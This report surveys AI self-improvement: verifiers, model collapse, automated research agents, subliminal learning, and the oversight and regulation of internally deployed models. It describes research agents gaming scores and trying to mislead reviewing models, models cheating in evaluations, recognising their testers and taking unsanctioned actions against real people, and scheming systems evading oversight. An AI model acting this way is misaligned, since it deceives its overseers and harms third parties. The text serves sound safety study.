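| 1 | Formal proof checkers and type systems | They cover few tasks |
| 2 | Tests, compilers and benchmarks | An output can pass and still be wrong, and agents eventually game any fixed test |
| 3 | Reward models and judge models | They are limited by their own competence, and training can exploit them |
| 4 | A model's own confidence, or agreement among its own answers | These signals are the easiest to game |

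Whether a program can check a model's answer depends partly on the answer's form. Suppose a mathematics problem asks for the largest set of points on a grid with no three in a line, and a proof that no larger set exists. A program can quickly check that no three of the points are in a line. *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad combinatorics, checks such constructions this way, but its program does not assess the written proof. If the model writes the proof in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm every step. A model could then train on accepted proofs for many rounds without learning from a false one.

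Most proofs are written in ordinary prose, so they need a judge. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, judges each proof with three separate runs of GPT-5.5 and accepts it if at least two runs pass it. If each run passed 10 percent of false proofs, and their mistakes were independent, at least two of the three would pass a false proof only 2.8 percent of the time. But runs of the same model may well make the same mistakes, and if they always did, the error rate would stay at 10 percent.

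A program can check little more than length and repetition in an essay on why rents rose in a city. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a system that combines such checks with questions for a judge, such as whether the content is correct, complete and clear. The system revises its own criteria as it works. One criterion it added is whether the response names a specific mechanism, constraint or historical fact as the root cause. An essay could meet this criterion by naming a zoning law that had no effect on rents.

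Scale Labs reports that training against lists of criteria can fail this way, with the judge's scores rising while true quality falls. It proposes a remedy that takes little extra compute, modelled on dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Revision without training has a related weakness. In a study of literary translation cited by Chen and colleagues, nine models improved the fluency and style of their drafts much more than the accuracy. A loop that revises essays may therefore improve their prose long before their arguments.

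The two tasks fit the claim, as does an experiment in which models criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55 percent, but a single verification step in the third round raised it again.

Other evidence fits less well. In one study of reinforcement learning for code, the reward was a pass-or-fail check, yet the success rate rose and then collapsed within a run, sometimes almost to zero. Another method improved code generation by training a model on its own samples without a verifier. In the *PostTrainBench* results, Opus 4.6 closed 28 percent of the gap on medical dialogue, which a model graded, and only 12 percent on AIME, where every answer is a number. That comparison is a weak test because the agents mostly trained on examples and seldom used the verifier as a reward. Still, even a perfect check helps little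 when the model being trained almost never produces a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues call their claim a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". The pattern may come partly from how researchers measure success. Real improvements are hard to demonstrate where the verifier is weak, so some gains in writing may have gone unnoticed.

### Model collapse and how to prevent it

Even correct output can make poor training data if it lacks variety. Model collapse is the loss of variety, and eventually of quality, when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose one document in 1,000 uses a rare dialect, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If the next model trains on 1,000 of its documents, the chance that none of them uses the dialect is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Once that happens, no later model in the chain can recover the dialect from generated text. With 10,000 documents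 the chance falls to about 0.005 percent, but anything that appears in only one document in 10,000 then has the same 37 percent chance of being lost.

The best-known evidence is a study in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that models trained repeatedly on their own output first lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate. Zenil later argued on theoretical grounds that this decline follows if the share of information from outside the training loop shrinks towards zero.

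Developers can avoid that condition by adding fresh data. In the example, if 100 of every 1,000 documents still come from the original human source, a lost dialect has about a 10 percent chance of reappearing in each generation. Filtering can also help. A proof checker adds outside information about which outputs are correct, so a model can learn from its own accepted proofs. But a filter can't restore anything that is missing, and a judge that rates standard language higher would remove the dialect sooner.

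Some research supports the view that collapse is an engineering problem. Diffusion models, which generate images, can train on their own pictures if developers control the build-up of errors. Systems that set their own problems can remain stable if developers control what enters the training data and tie the rewards to something outside the model. One study in the survey found that these systems normally collapse when either of these controls fails.

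These systems can also lose variety in their tasks. The copy that poses problems may settle on a narrow type that reliably earns it a reward, and the solver then practises little else. A verifier that checks only answers won't detect this, because every answer can still be correct.

Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody has established how much outside data or checking is enough. That amount will matter more if models need new material faster than people can write it.

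## Running a research project from question to result

Suppose a researcher notices that a chat model often agrees with users who are wrong, and she wants to know why. She hypothesizes that the people who graded its training answers rewarded agreement. She trains one copy of the model on all the graded answers and another without the answers that graders may have rewarded for agreeing. The second copy accepts fewer false claims, but it also contradicts users who are right. She has to work out what this means and whether to revise her hypothesis, try another or give up. If she ends up with a finding, she writes a paper and other researchers judge it.

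An agent that speeds up a kernel does only part of a research project, because a person has already chosen the question and the measure of success. Several groups have let agents run most of the research process. The results range from near-complete success to outright rejection, even among agents using the same model.

### A paper that passed peer review

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that *AutoResearch AI* places at L2. A person names a research area, and a language model builds up a collection of ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan of experiments. The system searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing papers. It then writes and runs the code, carries the best version from each stage into the next, and takes notes on the results. It writes the paper by filling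 in a conference template section by section, and an automated reviewer scores it.

With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers assessed 43 papers in all and knew that AI had written some of them, but not which ones. One AI paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

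The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At that rate, at least one of three average papers would be accepted about 97 percent of the time. Even if each paper had only a 30 percent chance, at least one would be accepted about two-thirds of the time. The team's own researchers judged one of the papers good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The accepted paper also reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about the limitations of deep learning.

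People chose the venue, and its theme set the topic. They filtered the output at every stage, checking whether an idea fitted the theme, whether the code did what the idea required and whether the formatting was correct. They did not edit the papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues point out that without this filter the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to pick those three, and deciding which ideas and results deserve attention is a large part of research.

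It isn't clear that the automated reviewer could have made that choice. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on papers that deserve acceptance and papers that don't, was 66 percent, the same as human reviewers achieved in an earlier study. But it made the opposite mistakes from the people. It accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers accepted only 17 percent. A system that relied on this reviewer alone would submit many weak papers.

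Human peer review is unreliable too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, another leading conference, assessed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many generated papers and announce only the acceptances. Lu, Lu and colleagues used a single venue and reported all three outcomes, so readers at least know how many papers failed.

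### Research with a number to raise

Some research problems have a numerical goal, so a program can judge the result. RE-Bench, introduced by METR in 2024, was an early test of this kind. Agents and human experts attempted seven machine learning engineering problems under time limits. It is now mostly of historical interest, and no single test has replaced it. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which measures success at reproducing published studies, rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

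Newer tests leave more of the method to the agent. *PostTrainBench* lets the agent choose how to do all of the post-training. MLS-Bench (2026) requires agents to devise better methods for existing machine learning systems, though they may change only a narrow part of each. Kirgis and colleagues consider it closer to real research. Both tests are still scored automatically.

For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents an open problem of this type: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People may face a similar problem later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model picks the better of two chat answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 percent if trained on correct labels. A method that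 brings the strong model to 70 percent with only the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem, the data and the score, and had given each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training examples. The agents came up with the specific methods, ran and analysed the experiments, and shared code and findings through a forum.

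The agents had more time and freedom than the two researchers. Assuming eight-hour days, the researchers spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also only adjusted known methods. The agents could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server. With so many tries at the same test questions, a method can score well partly because it happens to suit those questions.

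Results on new tasks are more informative. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, still double the human result. Their next-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was one that had scored 0.78. The team tested only this method, and used a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so other methods might still transfer.

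### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

A method developed to raise one score on one dataset can fail everywhere else. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used several tests at once to make this less likely. It targeted ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreement with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to retrain a small open model so that it showed the failure less. Each attempt trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

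An agent's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests of the same failure. Each result was the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the agent's method closed. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another scores 20 percent, the square root of 0.4 × 0.1. If it closes none of the gap on one of the tests, it scores zero, so an agent can't do well by working only on the easiest test. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one further test secret.

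Before training, the agent wrote a short paper explaining its method. The system then locked the text, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result. Monitoring models compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used test data or learned from a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the secret test. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did better in almost every comparison that used Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model in simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results are more convincing than high scores on the tests the agents were trying to do well on, though most of the models were much smaller than the ones companies release.

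For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents had little to beat on three of the seven, where no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities.

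The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest having people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

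Another experiment came closer to having a model help build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best set of about 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's score on that audit, so the gap might be wider on a different one.

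Agents in both projects also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and used that answer in place of the teacher's. Others worked out the hidden answers one at a time by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers, none of whom had predicted these tricks, disqualified the results.

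In the later project, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a test's format in its training data or tried to mislead the reviewing model. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard, but the monitor may have missed some cheating.

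### Research without a score

Many questions in AI research have no score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two such questions in the $3,000 experiment that R&D World reported. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a finished but unpublished paper without seeing the paper. The researchers who wrote the paper then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

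Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differs from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when changes in the data are harmless.

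For each research question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for GPUs and full web access. It could start other agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers. The agents read the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

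The original authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on the alarm scored 1. Both manuscripts also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the original researchers' early approaches, but the agents tested them on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped looking and argued that signals inside the model couldn't provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts can't show that all others would fail. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

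The agents ran their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents needed better data or a new approach, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both had several hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, and a person in that position would probably have tried something else.

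Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold to check whether their setup had caused the earlier problems. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes over time. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on early ideas. Its experiments were again too small, and it again made no new contribution.

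Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the manuscripts, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the AI reviewers criticised many of the same things, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. A more serious limitation is that the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had restricted on frontier AI research.

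### What a clear goal changes

The four projects divided the work in similar ways:

| Step | The AI Scientist | Weak-to-strong project | Ten alignment failures | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | People set the theme, AI proposed topics | People | People | People |
| Form hypotheses | AI | AI, from vague directions that people assigned | AI | AI |
| Design and run experiments | AI | AI | AI | AI |
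| Interpret results | AI | AI, with a score | AI, with a score | AI, with written reviews from other models |
| Decide what to do next | AI, but people filtered the output at each stage | AI | AI | AI |
| Write up | AI | AI shared findings, people wrote the report | AI described each method, people wrote the report | AI |
| Judge the outcome | Workshop reviewers | A scoring program, and people who removed cheats | Tests that people chose, and AI monitors | Authors of the original papers |

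Neither the amount of automation nor the choice of model explains the different outcomes. Agents did most of the steps between the question and the verdict in every case, and Claude Opus 4.8 did well against the ten alignment failures but badly on the unpublished questions.

The most likely explanation is the feedback the agents received. An agent that retrained a model against sycophancy got a score soon after each half-hour of training and could make many attempts. If only 2 percent of its ideas are good, it has about a 95 percent chance of trying at least one good idea in 150 attempts, compared with about 6 percent in three attempts, and it can use the scores to identify which ideas worked.

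On an open question, a failed experiment is also harder to interpret. The idea may be wrong, the dataset too small or the measurement bad, and a researcher has to work out which before she can choose the next step. The agents in the shadow evaluations usually blamed the idea. More attempts wouldn't have helped much, because the agents had no reliable way to recognise a good one. Kirgis and colleagues considered whether AI reviewers could do this instead. The reviewers rejected both bad papers, but the sample included no good paper, so the result doesn't show whether they would have accepted one.

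The judging criteria also differed. A familiar method gets full credit on a test if it raises the score, while a conference reviewer expects something new. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents tried many methods against sycophancy, and 98 percent of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on a published idea. That was a sensible way to fix the model, but a NeurIPS reviewer might well have rejected most of the resulting papers. Anthropic's blog gives the study a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title includes the word "well-characterized", which is more accurate because every failure in the main experiments already had public tests.

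The projects differed in more than the clarity of their goals. Five agents shared their results in the study of alignment failures, while a single agent led each shadow evaluation, where the research questions may also have been harder. But the pattern fits what companies have said about their own work. OpenAI's research intern takes on tasks that people have already defined. Kirgis and colleagues also mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, a job with a fairly clear target, and saved researchers several weeks. They note that the model's 81-page system card leaves this out.

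The errors in the shadow evaluations were easy for an expert to see, but the expert had already spent months on the same question. Someone who delegates a question to save time hasn't done that work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what could happen when nobody can check the work so thoroughly. It argues that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that both people and agents miss, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. A company would then be confident in a flawed safety method.

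### Choosing what to try next

Setting a research direction includes small decisions, such as which experiment to run this afternoon, and large ones, such as which problem deserves a year's work. Most of the evidence is about the small decisions.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents with a fixed goal benefit from a human starting point. In 30 runs, they told the agents to begin with one of the human researchers' ideas but let them abandon it after a fair try. In another 30, the agents chose their own approach. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

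Without assigned directions, by contrast, the nine agents in the weak-to-strong project a few months earlier soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. The later agents ran on a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them enough good ideas. When the researchers removed the survey in one sycophancy run, the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Human ideas therefore still seem to have mattered, but the agents could find them in published papers.

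Anthropic has also tested Claude on smaller decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

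Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The models look better here than they would in ordinary work, because the researcher had gone wrong in every moment tested. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also checked 127 other moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

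These two results can be used to estimate how often a model would win overall. If it wins 64 percent of comparisons when the researcher has gone wrong and 20 percent when she hasn't, it would win more than half only if she went wrong in over two-thirds of them. If she went wrong in one out of ten, the model would win about 24 percent. The estimate is rough, since the 20 percent covers several models and the judge was a Claude model that may share their preferences. But it suggests that Claude was more useful as a second opinion for a researcher who was stuck than as a replacement for her judgement.

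A more objective approach is to have models predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model reads a research goal and descriptions of two competing ideas, then predicts which will score higher on a set of benchmarks. The prediction is checked against the actual scores, so no judge is needed. General-purpose models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. The paper attributes this partly to how people used the models and argues that the ability to predict results has to be properly elicited.

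*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports that view. After training on a large set of past comparisons, fairly small models predicted outcomes at least as well as frontier models. But the data comes from public leaderboards in language processing, and the paper doesn't establish how much such predictions would improve a real search for ideas. A good predictor could save compute on experiments by putting the most promising ideas first. It would have been less help to the agent working on the alarm, which had reasonable ideas but didn't test them properly.

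Some researchers think agents could manage without good judgement if they can try enough ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues observe that an elegant method can lose to a simple one, and they question whether research needs taste or just variety. Anthropic similarly argues that agents might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would find. Trying many ideas worked in the weak-to-strong project, where each training run took less than two hours and the server returned a score. The approach is less promising for problems that need long experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so each attempted fix would take much longer to test.

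Their agents also can't start until someone has noticed a failure and built a test for it. The researchers propose training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI systems is likely to have. Until something like that works, a person has to decide that a problem exists and is worth solving.

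## Who checks the successor, and what outsiders can see

Besides testing a new model for known failures, someone has to read the code that trained it, decide what else to test, interpret the results and, if necessary, hold the model back. Human-AI projects vary a good deal, so the middle column of this table describes only a typical case.

| Check | Human-led | Human-AI | AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|
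| Reading the code | The author's colleagues | AI reads every change, and people read some of them | AI |
| Writing the tests | Staff | People decide what to test, and AI writes many of the questions and grades the answers | AI |
| Interpreting the results | The staff who ran the tests | People read AI summaries and a sample of the raw records | AI |
| Stopping the release | Managers | Managers, who rely on those summaries | AI applies a rule, and the process doesn't wait for a person |

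People will probably give up reading the code and raw test records first, because that takes the most time. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people already approved about half of all changes without writing a comment. People may well give up the power to stop a release last, because it takes little effort to keep. But a manager needs a reason to use that power, and the reason usually comes from someone who has read the code or the test records.

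The amount of unread work could grow quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI company, counting AI agents, would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. If a company had 5,000 people and 200,000 agents, each person would be responsible for the work of 40 agents.

Other checks disappear when people no longer do the work, even if nobody decides to drop them. An engineer explaining a change to a colleague sometimes realises it makes no sense. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe can refuse to work on it or go to a regulator. The release decision can also come too late, since companies use new models in their own research before they offer them to customers. In AI-only development, a model could finish building its successor before managers had decided whether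 to release the first model.

Human approval isn't always a real check either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, doubts that the judge would ever overrule the program. He expects people to find it even harder to resist a far more capable system that argues that its own successor is safe. Conitzer cites no data on judges, but the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggest that his worry is reasonable.

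### How a flaw passes from builder to successor

Suppose a model sometimes reports that it has run a test when it hasn't. Its developer asks it to write the program that rewards its successor for completing coding tasks. The program should run the tests itself, but the model writes one that only looks for the words "all tests passed" in the successor's report. The program rewards the successor for making that claim, whether or not it's true, so training strengthens the habit of reporting tests that were never run.

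The model that writes the reward for training its successor may also write the successor's evaluation. If both rely on the agent's report, the successor passes, and the test results seem to confirm the training results because both contain the same mistake. Human developers make such mistakes too, but different people often write the reward and the evaluation, so the same error is less likely to appear in both.

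A model can also pass on the habit of making false reports through the training data it generates. If it writes sample sessions for its successor to imitate, some of them will contain false reports, which a careful reader could find. But experiments in 2025 on "subliminal learning" suggested that a model can pass on a trait even through data that contains no visible sign of it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the original procedure with small open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. A student model, which never saw the instruction about the animal, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They then asked the student 50 differently worded questions about its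 preferences, 100 times each.

Before this training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on the outputs of a teacher model that favored wolves, student models mentioned them in up to 50.4 percent when trained and tested with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which gives the model's name and maker. The figure reached 97.9 percent when the instruction called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing. One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are entangled, so training that makes certain numbers more likely also makes an unrelated word more likely.

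The effect depends heavily on the training method. The students were trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small addition to them. It replaces a grid of weights *W* with *W* + (*α*/*r*) · *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two narrow grids. The rank *r* sets how narrow they are, and *α* sets the size of the change. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. With Qwen's standard instruction, the wolf figure was 20.8 percent at rank 8, peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10.3 percent at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the transmission of animal preferences disappeared.

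The students also mentioned wolves less often without a familiar prompt. When the researchers left the standard instruction out of the rank-32 student's test, the share of answers that did so dropped from 50.4 to 12.9 percent.

These limits make subliminal learning look like an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but they don't rule it out for a real successor. A company may well train and run its model with the same standard prompt. The 2025 experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains them, so the evidence for the LoRA explanation comes from small open models, and even among those, Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so it's unclear whether something as complicated as a goal would transfer the same way.

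A developer can at least look for the problem. According to Nief and colleagues, an earlier study by Schrodi and colleagues eliminated the effect by excluding from training the tokens that teacher and student predicted differently. Nobody could pick out those tokens by reading lists of numbers, but a company that has both models can find them automatically.

### Reviewers with the builder's blind spots

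AI reviewers can read far more than people can, and Anthropic's analysis of past incidents showed that they also find faults skilled engineers miss. They help most when they miss different flaws from the human reviewers. Suppose a person and an AI system each overlook 30 of 100 flaws. If their misses are unrelated, about nine flaws get past both. This estimate is too optimistic if the AI reviewer is the same model that wrote the code, because the remaining flaws are mostly ones the model failed to recognise while it worked. A fresh copy of the model may catch some of them, but it could easily overlook more than 30 of the 100.

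It is unclear how often this happens at AI companies. Chen and colleagues' survey found that model judges favour their own answers, and the ZGCM team needed human experts to catch errors that several models shared. But in Kirgis and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer found many of the faults that later caused the papers to fail, and the agents did not fix them. A company that automates its checks therefore has to decide whether an AI reviewer can block a change or only comment on it.

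A model can also cheat on a test or recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In an experiment published in April, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite initial countermeasures. A model that knows who is testing it could behave better than it would in actual use.

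Tests can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents attacked an outside company during a test in July 2026.

AI may also help invent better safeguards, as Anthropic's agents did for ten known kinds of bad behaviour. Conitzer welcomes some help of this kind but thinks fully automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is close to a contradiction in terms. If an AI system does all the later alignment research, building that system is the last alignment work people do, and they must get it right without knowing what its successors will be like. He allows that a system that could faithfully simulate human beings might be an exception, but he considers such a system infeasible at present.

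Conitzer also points to safety failures from the past two years that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated, such as models that reason their way out of their safety training. This is a good argument against handing all the research to AI, but a much weaker one against the arrangement Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose, where people build the tests and refine the methods that agents find.

### Models at work before anyone outside sees them

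Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why companies might do more of it. A strong model can take over the work of a company's researchers, which is the scarcest and most valuable work in the company. A leading company can then use the model to extend its lead, so it has a reason to keep the model from competitors.

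The primer by Stix and colleagues concentrates on two dangerous scenarios for future systems. A scheming system, which covertly pursues goals of its own, could gain access and resources through its research work. A company could also accumulate great power before governments or the public noticed. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, restrict who may use the most advanced models, and set up a board and a team to oversee them. They also recommend that companies share evaluation results with selected staff and government agencies, and plan jointly with governments for emergencies.

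The model a company uses internally can differ greatly from the version customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other models. Once a product is public, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers must submit detailed plans before testing them.

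AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, raised the problem in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia, the letter warns that companies increasingly use their most capable models for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments could learn about new capabilities very late. It also warns that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems. Any errors those systems miss could affect later generations of models.

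The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Inc. Russia reports that the directors acknowledge they are unsure when progress will accelerate or by how much, and that many of their figures come from the developers' own assessments.

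AISI plans to draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. This choice of subjects suggests it thinks governments lack evidence about what internal models do, how much of the research AI carries out, and whether the safeguards work. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should be able to check developers' risk management.

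British testers at AISI currently depend on voluntary agreements for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October, AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, according to press reports, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI also said that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

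### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both explicitly mention internal use. In Europe, the relevant text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how companies that sign it can comply with the EU AI Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
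|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law since September 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| General safety plan | Must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight | Same | Must cover serious risks over the model's whole life cycle |
| Regular reports | Confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | Same | Detailed report when a model goes on the market, with updates after material changes |
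| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Report incidents at any stage, even if the company never releases the model |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The duties in the table follow Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis, which predates Mondaq's report of the final New York text, so details of that act may have changed since.

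Both state acts require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company could run a model in its research for weeks and still call the work testing. The quarterly reports contain summaries, not the underlying test data, and neither act gives regulators an independent way to check the summaries.

New York also requires large developers to register, so the state knows whom to ask, but not which models they use internally. California has no register, but it protects whistleblowers among the employees who handle critical safety risks. Kwon and Casper don't find that protection in the New York act. Whistleblowing requires somebody who knows what is happening, so it will become less useful if AI takes over those employees' jobs.

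The European rules may reach further, but their limits remain untested. The AI Act counts a system as in service when a company supplies it for its own use, and it exempts only systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper conclude that the act covers most operational use of general-purpose models inside companies, and that using models to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for the exemption. But the code requires the detailed model report only when a company places a model on the market. If a company uses a model only internally, regulators would mostly see the general safety plan and reports of serious incidents.

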